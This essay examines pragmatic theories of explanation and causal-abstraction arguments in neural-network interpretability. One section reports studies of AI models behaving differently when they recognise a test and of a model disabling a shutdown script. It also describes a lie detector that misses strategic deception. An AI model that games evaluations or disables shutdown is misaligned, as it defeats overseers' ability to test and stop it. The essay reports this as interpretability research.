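Without a shared theory of how neural networks compute, researchers cannot use accepted science to decide what is relevant to explaining one. Many writers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning outputs understandable to people, look to the audience instead. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, report one such view, in which explanations result from interactions and a learner's needs, knowledge and goals determine what counts as one.

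An audience might choose the question, the level of detail, or the form of the answer, such as a sentence, a diagram or a list of rules. It might also set the standard of success, for instance by counting an explanation as good if it makes people trust the system, or decide what is relevant to the question. The objection that anything can explain anything threatens an account only if the audience sets the standard of success or decides what is relevant.

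The equality network checks whether the relation within one pair of items matches the relation within another. An audience might ask why its output was positive rather than 0 on (1,1,1,0), want the steps of the algorithm rather than the weights, and prefer a diagram. None of these choices affects what happens when somebody swaps activations between inputs. A diagram in which the unit h1 alone stands for the relation within the first pair is wrong even if the audience finds it clear, because it predicts the wrong result for 5 of the 16 kinds of swap. But if clarity to the audience is enough for an explanation to succeed, this diagram can succeed. And if the audience decides what is relevant, even a fact about the Danube can explain the output, as in Kitcher and Salmon's argument.

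### Choosing the question

Van Fraassen argued that the relevance relation changes with context, using N. R. Hanson's example of a fatal road accident. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brakeblock, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, reply that all four cite parts of one causal model, and that each cites the part useful to his audience. The barrister is talking to a jury and the carriage-builder to engineers. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, a list of internal injuries would not help. Any of the four could also be wrong, as the planner would be if the shrubbery were too low to block the view.

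Computer scientists have a similar account of decisions by machine-learning systems. In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) argue that people ask for an explanation when a decision conflicts with what they believed, and that an adequate answer shows them which belief to revise. In their example, a bank turns down a woman who earns €50,000 a year and tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned €100,000. Formally, the explanation describes a smallest change to her data that would change the classifier's output.

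There can be several such changes. Suppose the classifier approves everyone who earns at least €100,000, and also men who earn at least €50,000. The bank's answer is then true, but she would also have got the loan on her actual salary if she had been a man. Asher and colleagues therefore add that a fair explanation must expose biases that might harm the person who asked. The bank's answer could satisfy her completely and still fail this requirement.

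A loan applicant's interests determine which true statements she should hear, but they cannot make a false statement true. If the bank falsely told her that she would have got the loan had she been ten years younger, anyone could refute this by running the classifier again with her age changed. However, this test covers only inputs and outputs, because Asher and colleagues deliberately exclude the system's internal states. Two networks that make the same decisions by different algorithms would therefore get the same explanations.

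### How true is true enough?

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lets the audience influence how accurate an explanation has to be. Traditional theories require an explanation to be true. Páez thinks opaque models such as deep neural networks make this impossible, because nobody can trace their successes and failures to particular causal paths in the hidden layers. He proposes aiming for understanding instead, which can rest partly on falsehoods. For example, a map of an underground railway gets the distances and tunnel routes wrong, but people can use it because it has the right lines, stations and intersections.

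How closely a simplified model must fit the original depends on its purpose. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that a model can be "true enough", for instance because it fails only in cases we don't care about. This gives the audience a good deal of say in whether a model fits closely enough. For example, the claim about h1 fails only when a first pair is (0,1), and an audience that never expects to meet such inputs could call it true enough.

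Páez limits this power by also requiring that a simplified model be as faithful as possible to the original and that the explainer fully disclose its limitations. The explainer therefore has to add that the claim about h1 doesn't hold for (0,1). The restricted claim is true of the remaining inputs, where h2 is always 0 for the first pair and h1 alone determines the output. An explainer who leaves out the restriction has given a bad explanation even if nobody in the audience minds.

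Páez does not consider his view a version of van Fraassen's. In a footnote, he says that van Fraassen's and Achinstein's theories give explanation no objectivity. He also warns that the word "explanation" loses any definite meaning if it covers whatever makes a model easier to understand. He rejects methods that only track how outputs vary with inputs, because their users would be trusting the model as they would an oracle, without knowing whether a pattern in past data will continue to hold.

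His reason for giving up on true explanations now looks too strong. He points out that training and data selection involve randomness, but a decision can still be traced once training has fixed the weights. Swapping activations reveals causal paths in hidden layers, as the work on addition in GPT-J showed, although it leaves much unexplained. His own proposal also sets a low standard for describing the mechanism. He recommends approximating a network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree. A tree can reproduce a network's decisions over a wide range of inputs without going through the same steps. If "faithful" means only that the decisions agree, a tree can be wrong about the range of inputs over which they agree, but a difference in how it and the network compute does not count as an error.

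### Hypnosis and empty explanations

If the audience's reaction makes an explanation good, explainers could produce that reaction without explaining anything. Kim (2018), who supports pragmatic theories, raises this problem in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*. He thinks a correct explanation may be bad for its audience, as when a kindergartner who wants to know why his brother has Down's syndrome is given a research paper on chromosomes. But he also asks why we shouldn't hypnotise surgeons if the only aim is to make more doctors trust an AI's diagnoses.

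Explanations can raise trust without containing any information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues studied this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), following up a finding from social psychology that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one. In their laboratory study, 30 people in three groups used a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and the third got "placebic" ones, which had the form of a reason but no content. The groups given placebic and real explanations reported similar levels of trust. With about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

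Steyvers and colleagues found a related effect with language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). Participants judged how likely it was that a model had answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions correctly. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, though the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Unlike the placebic explanations, the longer ones added content, but that content was not evidence that the answer was right. Anyone who judged explanations by the trust they produce would still have preferred the longer ones.

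Kim's solution is a "grasp-ability test", under which an explanation is good to the extent that the audience, after hearing it, can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The explanation must also be reasonably accurate about the AI's internal workings, and the audience must not be getting the answers right by luck. Suppose a system labels a picture of a red bird as a cardinal and explains that a scarlet tanager would have had black wings. Someone who understands this should be able to say that the bird would have been less likely to count as a cardinal if its wings had been black. To rule out luck, the tester can ask several such questions, since someone who is guessing has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five two-option questions all right.

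A surgeon would fail this test if a hypnotist had only made the surgeon trust the diagnostic system. The hypnotist could perhaps also implant answers to the questions, but only the system determines which answers are correct. Kim's audience therefore does not decide what counts as success.

The audience does still influence which questions are relevant, which matters in Kim's other example. A bank's AI rejects a Black applicant. The bank submits ten equally qualified fake applications, and the AI accepts all five from white applicants but only two of the five from Black applicants. The bank then finds that the AI had linked African American names to zip codes with high poverty, and poverty to repayment. Kim's test question is what would have happened if the applicant's name had sounded more white. But someone who wrongly believed that the AI penalises names directly, without using zip codes,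 would also answer correctly. A question about the same name with a different zip code might expose the mistake, but an applicant who only wants to prove discrimination has little reason to ask it. That applicant could be satisfied with the wrong account, and only the requirement that an account be accurate about the AI's internal workings would rule it out.

### Truth as one purpose among others

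Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience information that enables it to draw the inferences needed for certain purposes. These are the purposes that matter in the conversation about the system, which may differ from what the audience itself wants.

Audience-relative accounts work well when the audience's purposes are demanding. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. It uses a linear function of nine features and was 88% accurate on external validation data. Neuroscientists can easily compare it with earlier research, so for them it is highly explainable. A doctor deciding whether to use it at a hospital with a different kind of patient needs to know whether the same correlations will hold there. Nobody can tell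 her with confidence, because antidepressants, childhood poverty and experience with meditation can all affect activity in one of the brain networks the predictions depend on. The model is therefore not fully explainable for her purpose, even if its developers reassure her.

Nyrup and Robinson also confront Kitcher and Salmon's objection. In their example, an AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. Suppose the conversation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. Information about the stars could then be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this result but deny that it is very damaging, because coherence is rarely the only purpose and the same information would be a bad explanation in any conversation where accuracy also matters. They compare "good explanation"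 to "big", which has clear conditions once we know whether we are talking about atoms or people.

They add that critics lose very little if truth is left out of the definition, because critics can still object that the astrological story is false, or that it is paternalistic to give relatives nothing but a coherent story. Building truth into the definition would not end the argument, since a believer in astrology would insist that the story is true. They also want to leave room for the view that insisting on accuracy would be inappropriate in some cases, such as that of a dying patient.

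The point about believers is correct, but it concerns how to win an argument rather than what makes an explanation wrong. A truth condition would make the astrological story a bad explanation of the prediction even if everyone in the room were content with it, whereas without one the story is bad only if somebody's purpose requires truth. Nyrup and Robinson say that misleading uses of explanation are parasitic on its normal function, which is to improve understanding. But they define understanding as the ability to draw the inferences that the purpose requires, so their account cannot exclude a false story when the purpose doesn't require a true one. If a conversation's only purpose were to reassure a company's customers, a false account of the company's network could be a good explanation.

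Nyrup and several new co-authors revised the framework in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (2026). According to the abstract in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, the quality of an explanation depends on technical properties such as faithfulness and on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts. Faithfulness therefore counts in its own right, which the relatives' purposes did not guarantee. But the astrological story could still count as good if fitting people's goals can make up for a lack of faithfulness.

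### Leaving relevance to the user

*Explanation from Specification* explicitly leaves relevance to the user. The user describes the kind of explanation they want, which supplies van Fraassen's relevance relation R, and an algorithm designer then builds a program that produces explanations of that kind. For example, a chemist may want to know which part of a molecule led a network to classify it as it did. R is then the relation between a graph and its subgraphs, and an existing method searches for a small subgraph that carries a lot of information about the network's output. *Explanation from Specification* notes the objection that van Fraassen left R unspecified, and acknowledges that having the user specify it only postpones the problem.

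The designer must still produce an accurate local proxy, a stand-in that matches the network near the input in question, so the user does not control everything. Suppose a user wants a classifier's decisions explained by the positions of the planets. If the decisions do not vary with those positions, the designer can show that no accurate proxy using them exists. The approach explicitly allows for this outcome.

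However, requiring accuracy does not rule out a code. Suppose a program prints "the Danube flows into the Black Sea" whenever the equality network's output is positive, and "the Rhine flows into the North Sea" whenever it is 0. Anyone who knows the code can recover the network's verdict without error. If an accurate proxy only has to match the network's verdicts, this program is perfectly accurate, and both of its sentences are true. To reject it, we would have to say that rivers are not relevant to the verdict, but in this scheme the user decides what is relevant.

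Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, question whether a model contains explanations and suggest that they may instead emerge from the interplay of the model, its interpreters, the datasets, the tools and the social setting. They propose interfaces that present several explanations, possibly contrasting, for people to negotiate. Presenting contrasting explanations is sensible if they contrast because they answer different questions. But if two explanations imply incompatible results for the same swap of activations, negotiation cannot make both right. A theory on which explanations only emerge from use would need to add something about the network itself to account for this limit.

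### Requiring a cause

Harding and colleagues instead fix what is relevant before considering the audience. On their account, "the house burned down because its roof was thatched" is true only if the thatch was an actual cause of the fire, which means, roughly, that it helped cause this particular fire. They present this restriction as a way to avoid Kitcher and Salmon's objection, and note that van Fraassen's followers could adopt it too. The course of the Danube did not cause the equality network's output, so it cannot explain that output.

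The listener's interests then determine how good a true explanation is. Harding and colleagues measure this by how much hearing the explanation improves the result the listener can expect from the decision he faces. The decision can be very abstract. For a listener with no particular plans, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which he picks a variable and scores if changing it would change the fact he asked about.

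In their main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who also has a thatched roof, asks why. He thinks it equally likely that such fires require only thatch, only drought, both, or either one. Replacing his roof has a payoff of 0, while keeping it has a payoff of 1 if such fires require only drought and −1 otherwise. In fact, the fire required both, so he should replace the roof.

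Bob tends to choose the better option, but not always. With the model's rationality parameter set to 1, the probability that he replaces the roof is 1/(1 + eᵛ), where v is the payoff he expects from keeping it. The results below assume he takes each answer at face value.

| What Bob hears | Is it true? | Expected payoff of keeping the roof | Probability that he replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | −1/2 | 62% |
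| "Because the roof was thatched" | Yes | −1 | 73% |
| "Because there was a drought" | Yes | −1/3 | 58% |
| "Because of the thatch alone; the drought played no part" | No | −1 | 73% |

The two true answers each rule out one of his four possibilities, so they are equally informative. Yet the answer about the thatch helps him, and the answer about the drought makes him less likely to choose correctly than if he had heard nothing. The false answer is as useful as the best true one. Usefulness therefore cannot distinguish a true explanation from a false one here. Only the causal condition does, since the drought was in fact a cause. (The full theory also lets Bob consider why the speaker chose that answer over others, which would change these figures.)

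### Success on tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team applies a standard of usefulness to research rather than to conversations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on "proxy tasks", the team's term for tests that stand in for its safety goals.

The leading example concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% in Anthropic's existing tests because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind emphasises that this worked with a very incomplete understanding of the model. It also warns that in such work it is hard to verify that a behaviour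 depends on awareness of the test and is not a side effect of the intervention. Either explanation could account for the rise to 8%.

Some proxy tasks test whether an explanation is correct. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to discover it. A colleague with a mistaken theory fails this task, however many people find it convincing. Google DeepMind adds that when a project's aim is to understand something, the task can be to make a falsifiable prediction and test it. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

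In the team's study of shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This is good evidence that confusion rather than a strong drive to survive explains the behaviour, but it is almost no evidence of how the network resolves conflicts between instructions, since many mechanisms could produce the same compliance. The team did not have to choose between these mechanisms because it wanted to know whether the behaviour was benign.

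Much of the published disagreement is about research strategy. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objects that focusing on impact and results within ten years steers people away from important scientific discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from incremental work. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it.

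*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers measure both understanding and success at intervention, the second measure displaces the first in practice. Researchers then keep the methods that beat simpler baselines, whether or not those methods helped anyone understand the model. The paper also warns that methods that put a model's activations into words can invent the thoughts they are supposed to report.

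The Google DeepMind team recognises a version of this danger. It gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark but misses strategic deception, because it catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. The team can call this a failure because it treats tasks as stand-ins for something else, rather than defining a good explanation as one that succeeds on a task. Anyone who adopted that definition would have to accept the false answer about the thatch as a good explanation.

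### Which satisfying explanations can be wrong

| Account | What the audience or use decides | What it does not decide | Can an explanation satisfy its audience and be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asher and colleagues | Which puzzle to solve | Whether the stated change alters the output | Yes, about inputs and outputs |
| Páez | Detail, form and closeness of fit | Fidelity within stated limits | Yes, about where the simplified model holds |
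| Kim | Which what-if questions matter | The correct answers, and reasonable accuracy | Yes, including about internal workings |
| Nyrup and Robinson | The purpose, and so whether truth matters | Whether the information serves the purpose | Only if the purpose requires truth |
| *Explanation from Specification* | The relevance relation | Accuracy as a local proxy | Yes, about the output, but not about relevance |
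| Harding and colleagues | How useful a true explanation is | Whether the cited factor was a cause | Yes, about causes |
| Google DeepMind | Which tasks matter | The result of the test | Yes, if the task tests the explanation |

The accounts of Kim and of Harding and colleagues identify the most relevant ways a claim about which algorithm a network runs can be wrong, since accuracy about internal workings and actual causes both concern what happens inside the network. But Harding and colleagues assume that we already have a causal model with definite variables, such as thatch and drought. In a neural network, the obvious variables are activations, whereas the algorithm for the equality task uses B1 and B2, which correspond to parts of the network only through an alignment map. The explanation "because B1 was 1 and B2 was 0" therefore cites a cause inside the network only if the map is legitimate.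 If an audience could choose any map, it would regain much of the control over relevance that the causal condition removed.

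## Why any network can be matched to any algorithm when the alignment map is unrestricted

The alignment map connects an explanation of a network to the network itself, just as the relevance relation in van Fraassen's theory connects an explanation to the thing explained. Causal abstraction constrains the map more than van Fraassen's definitions constrain relevance, because swaps must have the results the algorithm predicts. However, the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the map may be, so almost any algorithm that gives the right outputs can be matched to the network.

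### A circuit that becomes another when relabelled

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a second circuit for the equality task. Let eq(a, b) be 1 if a equals b, and 0 otherwise. The circuit has two middle variables and an output:

- D1 = eq(x1, x2)
- D2 = eq(eq(x1, x2), eq(x3, x4))
- C = D2

D2 is already the final answer, and the output copies it. D1 records whether the first pair is the same, but nothing later in the circuit uses it, so removing D1 doesn't change any output.

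We can also describe the same circuit with two new variables, B1 = D1 and B2 = eq(D1, D2). This relabelling is invertible, because D2 = eq(B1, B2). B2 is 1 exactly when the second pair is the same. If D1 is 1, then D2 is 1 exactly when the second pair is the same, and B2 equals D2. If D1 is 0, then D2 is 1 exactly when the second pair differs, and B2 is the opposite of D2. The output is eq(B1, B2), so under its new labels the circuit is the equality algorithm.

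Interventions become more complicated under this alignment, because changing one variable of the equality algorithm means changing two variables of the original circuit together. To change B1 alone, we have to leave B2 as it was, and since B2 depends on both D1 and D2, changing D1 usually requires adjusting D2 as well. To fix B1 at 0, we set D1 to 0 and change D2's rule so that D2 is 1 exactly when x3 and x4 differ. To fix B1 at 1, we set D1 to 1 and make D2 equal to 1 exactly when x3 and x4 are the same.

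The table shows what happens with (1,1,1,0) as the base and (1,0,0,0) as the source.

| Run | D1, D2 | B1, B2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,1,0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source (1,0,0,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base with D1 from source | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base with B1 from source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The algorithm predicts an output of 1 after the swap, because the two values in the source's first pair differ, and so do the two in the base's second pair. Swapping D1 alone does not produce this output. Swapping B1 does, but only by setting D2 to 1, a value D2 had in neither run. Over all 256 combinations of base and source, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.5 when D1 alone stands for B1, and 1 with the relabelling.

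Harding and colleagues required an explanation to cite an actual cause. Whether the sameness of the first pair is a cause inside this circuit depends on the labels. Under the original labels, only D1 records it, and D1 has no effect on anything, but under the new labels only B1 records it, and B1 affects the output. The original circuit also has no separate variable for the second comparison. We get one only by applying eq to D1 and D2, an extra step that is part of the relabelling.

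Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people will feel the circuit does not really implement the equality algorithm. If a child solved the task this way, with two shapes as the first pair and two faces as the second, we might not want to say she represents whether the faces have the same expression.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable relabelling almost always exists. Take any neural network and any algorithm for the task that the network performs. Under five assumptions, there is an invertible map for each layer that makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts, so that the IIA is 1. The swaps may use any values that arise from real inputs, including values that arise after earlier swaps. The assumptions are these:

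1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of all finite strings of text and of all digital images of a given size.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
3. Every possible output remains within reach at every layer, which means that some setting of that layer's activations would make the network choose it without a tie.
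4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order from input to output, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

The fifth assumption limits what "any algorithm" means. No map can make a network that adds count as an implementation of multiplication, because the two produce different outputs even without interventions.

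The second and third assumptions are the most open to doubt. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers, the networks behind most language models, when their weights are random real numbers. The proof ignores the rounding that computers do. They also checked 1,280,000 random inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in principle if a language model's final layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, although in practice models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

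The hand-built equality network violates the second assumption, which rules out at least one false account of it, an algorithm that needs information the network discards. This algorithm stores a copy of x1 and works out the answer from the copy and the other three items. If the base is (0,0,0,0) and the source is (1,1,0,0), swapping the copy should change the verdict to "no match", because the first pair becomes 1 and 0 while the items in the second pair are still equal. But the network's first hidden layer responds only to differences within each pair, so both inputs set all its units to 0. Swapping activations between these identical states changes nothing, whatever the alignment map, and the verdict stays "match".

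### How the proof works

A small case shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose another network solves the equality task for the same sixteen inputs, but has a hidden layer that maps each input to a different activation vector. We can number the inputs by reading them as binary, so (1,1,1,0) is 14 and (1,0,0,0) is 8.

Sixteen patterns of activation occur when nobody intervenes. The map redescribes each pattern with new coordinates, one for B1, one for B2 and at least one spare. We can set every coordinate to the number of the input, so the pattern for (1,1,1,0), which is input 14, becomes (14, 14, 14). The first coordinate then contains the input number, which we can use to look up the value of B1. The first two values in input 14 are equal, so B1 is 1.

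If nothing is swapped, inverting the map gives back the original activations, so the network runs as usual and its output is correct by the fifth assumption.

Swapping B1 from input 8 into a run on input 14 gives the coordinates (8, 14, 14). No input produces this mixture, so we are still free to decide which activations it stands for. B1 is 0 for input 8 and B2 is 0 for input 14, so the algorithm predicts "match". We therefore let (8, 14, 14) stand for some unused pattern of activations that makes the network output "match". The third assumption guarantees that at least one such pattern exists. Because a small enough change in activations does not alter the output, there is a region of such patterns around it. Each mixture can therefore have its own pattern, which keeps the map invertible.

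The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Even if the list of inputs is infinite, there are enough real numbers to give each state a different number in every coordinate. The spare coordinate stores the earlier variables for use in later layers.

In this construction, the network supplies only a record of the input and the ability to produce each output. Whoever builds the map works out what should happen after each swap, then chooses activations that make it happen. So the perfect IIA is not evidence of how the network gets from the input to the output.

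### Maps learned from data

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned. They chose an algorithm, trained a map so that the results of swaps would agree with the algorithm, and measured the IIA on new swaps. The simplest maps matched the algorithm's variables directly to neurons. Linear maps first applied something like a rotation to the layer. Non-linear maps were invertible neural networks, which the researchers could make more complex by adding layers or units.

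Their first network had three hidden layers of 16 units each. It was over 99% accurate on a version of the equality task in which each item was a list of four numbers. They tested the algorithm that compares both pairs separately, and another that has a variable only for the first comparison. With linear maps, the IIA of both fell substantially in the third layer, so a researcher might have concluded that the network stores the comparisons in the earlier layers. With a non-linear map, however, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

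They then used networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. As the networks trained, simpler maps also began to reach high scores.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. The network was shown three pairs of items and had to answer "true" if the items in the second pair matched each other and so did those in at least one other pair. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs are both matching pairs, checks the same for the second and third, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. A rival algorithm has one variable for whether the second pair matches and another for whether the first or third does. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to carry the first algorithm's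 variables in its second layer, where direct and linear maps gave that algorithm a perfect IIA and the rival about 0.75. The non-linear map almost eliminated the difference. When they instead trained a network to use the rival, the first algorithm scored about 0.65 with the simpler maps, and both algorithms scored perfectly with the non-linear one. With a powerful enough map, the test could not be used to tell which of the two algorithms the network had been trained to use.

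The same thing happened with language models. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second of the two named, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models had learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before, perhaps because their activations had become too similar for the map to extract the necessary information.

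For the largest model, the researchers also varied the map's complexity and tracked the results through training. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, when the weights were random, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. One-layer and two-layer maps became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

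The random models don't solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them. They can still score perfectly because the map changes the activations during a swap and can learn to insert ones that lead to the right name. If the base and the source are the same sentence, however, inverting the map restores the original activations, and the model gives its own answer, which is no better than a guess. A random model can therefore get a perfect score only if the test leaves such cases out. Measuring the model's ordinary accuracy, as Sutter and colleagues also did, is enough to identify the random models, but it does not help to choose between rival algorithms for a model that has learned the task.

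### Rocks, walls and input memories

Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. If he was right, a rock runs every program a mind could run, so running the right program cannot be what makes something a mind.

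Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation from its surroundings constantly alters the rock, so it is never in the same total state twice, and its states in the seven minutes can be labelled s1 to s7. If A stands for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. Other groupings can match the same seven minutes to other automata. John Searle argued more informally that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

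Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence of states. A system that implements an automaton must also make the right transitions if its circumstances are slightly different, or if it starts in a state it didn't enter this time. Causal abstraction has a requirement of this kind, since a swap tests what the network would do if an internal value were different.

But Chalmers found that this requirement rules out too little. Suppose a system gives the right output for every input, and has a memory that enters a different state for every sequence of inputs and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. He proved that this system implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, an automaton might test whether a number is prime and then answer 0 either way. A device that always answers 0 implements this automaton if we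 attach such a memory and dial, although it never tests for primes.

This is very close to the theorem about networks. A layer that has a different state for each input acts as an input memory, and the theorem assumes that the network solves its task, so the outputs are already right. Putnam concluded from his own version, for automata with inputs and outputs, that having a certain functional organisation would mean no more than behaving in a certain way. The corresponding conclusion for interpretability is that, if any map is allowed, saying that a network runs a particular algorithm adds almost nothing to saying that its outputs are correct, and researchers could learn about as much by testing only its inputs and outputs.

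Chalmers responded by switching to combinatorial-state automata, in which each state is a list of parts. To implement one, a system needs a separate physical region for each part and must behave correctly for every possible recombination of the parts. A fake implementation is still possible if every part keeps a record of all the parts at the previous step. But with three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, which is impossible for any realistic system. Chalmers admitted that such systems remain logically possible and that his definition wrongly counts them as implementations. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but did not work out what that means. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories designed to avoid Putnam's and Searle's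 conclusion are still consistent with a weaker version of it.

Chalmers's answer does not protect interpretability, even though swapping one variable between two runs is a way of recombining parts. The alignment map can mix all the neurons in a layer before dividing the result into parts, so the parts no longer correspond to separate regions of the network. Chalmers insisted on separate regions because the requirement that states have parts loses its force if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system may determine the value of each part.

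The theorem also avoids the explosion in size because a real number has unlimited digits, so a single coordinate can hold a complete record. Real computers store activations with limited precision, so the construction in the proof would eventually run out of digits. But the learned maps reached perfect scores on ordinary hardware, so this limit offers little protection in practice.

### Accepting that every algorithm is implemented

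Geiger and colleagues consider the theorem a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, because it satisfies causal conditions that many philosophers had expected to block such arguments. But they are inclined to accept its conclusion. If causal explanation is about control and about what would have happened if things had been different, the unrestricted map is enough. Anyone who has the map can change one variable of the algorithm, leave the others alone and get the predicted output. Geiger and colleagues also suggest reading the proof as a method for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm.

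They therefore distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. A network may implement a great many algorithms, but they hold that only some of these explain it well, and which ones do depends partly on the goals and background knowledge of the people who want the explanation. The appropriate restrictions on the map may also vary with the type of system and the task. On this view, the relabelled circuit does implement the equality algorithm, and we are reluctant to say so because of our sense of what makes a good explanation.

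This position is consistent, but it changes what researchers are disagreeing about when they propose different algorithms for one network. If implementation is always relative to a map, two researchers can propose different algorithms and both be right, each under a different map. They can't use the control that Geiger and colleagues describe to choose between the algorithms, because each algorithm gives equally good control under its own map. They have to choose the map on some other basis, and if that basis is people's interests, the audience decides which algorithm counts as the explanation.

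### How far the parallel with Kitcher and Salmon goes

Kitcher's argument used a relation defined by listing a single pair. The proof by Sutter and colleagues also lists pairs, matching each mixture of coordinates that a swap can produce with activations that give the desired output. The proof is even more like the version of the Danube answer that earned full marks by including a conditional nobody would believe without knowing the output. In the proof, we use the algorithm's prediction to choose the activations, then count it as a success when the network's output agrees with that prediction.

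Researchers also face a dilemma like the one Kitcher and Salmon posed for van Fraassen. Sutter and colleagues call this one the "non-linear representation dilemma". Researchers can allow every map, which makes the test trivial, or allow only linear maps, which assumes that networks store information linearly. But researchers use these tests partly to find out how networks store information. The assumption is known to be false for some small networks trained to repeat sequences, although Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map. The linear maps kept pace with the largest Pythia model's accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues are tempted to take as support for linear storage, though they say they cannot formally justify this intuition.

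However, the theorem is narrower than Kitcher's construction, which works for any two truths. It covers only algorithms that compute the right output from the input, fit inside the network and use information that the network keeps. The course of the Danube is not part of the input, so it cannot be a variable in any of these algorithms. An unrestricted map still allows far too many explanations, but they all describe ways the task could be done.

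A more important difference is that anyone can create a relevance relation by writing it down, but writing down the map in the proof requires knowing in advance how the network responds to every input and every swap. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and stress that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map will work for new inputs.

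One of their own tests shows that training may not find a map even though the theorem guarantees that one exists. Besides the two algorithms that compare pairs, they tried to match the small equality network to the algorithm that keeps a copy of the first item. IIA for this algorithm stayed near 50% with every type of map, and did not rise above 55% even on the 1,280,000 swaps used for training. With only 1,000 training swaps, the non-linear map could fit over 99% of them. The trained map was apparently powerful enough to memorise a small sample but not to represent the complicated map that the theorem guarantees.

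The activations suggest why this algorithm was hard to fit. The network kept all the tested inputs apart, but it had pushed many of them very close together. In the input space, the closest two examples that agreed on both comparisons were about half as far apart as the closest two that did not. In the third hidden layer, they were about 1/45 as far apart. The network had almost discarded the details of the individual items but kept the results of the comparisons. The failure to learn a map is therefore some evidence about what the network does, even though a perfect map may exist. Geiger and colleagues say that Sutter and colleagues found the necessary maps strikingly difficult to learn, but this is true mainly of this algorithm. The maps for the other two were easy enough to learn, even for a network with random weights.

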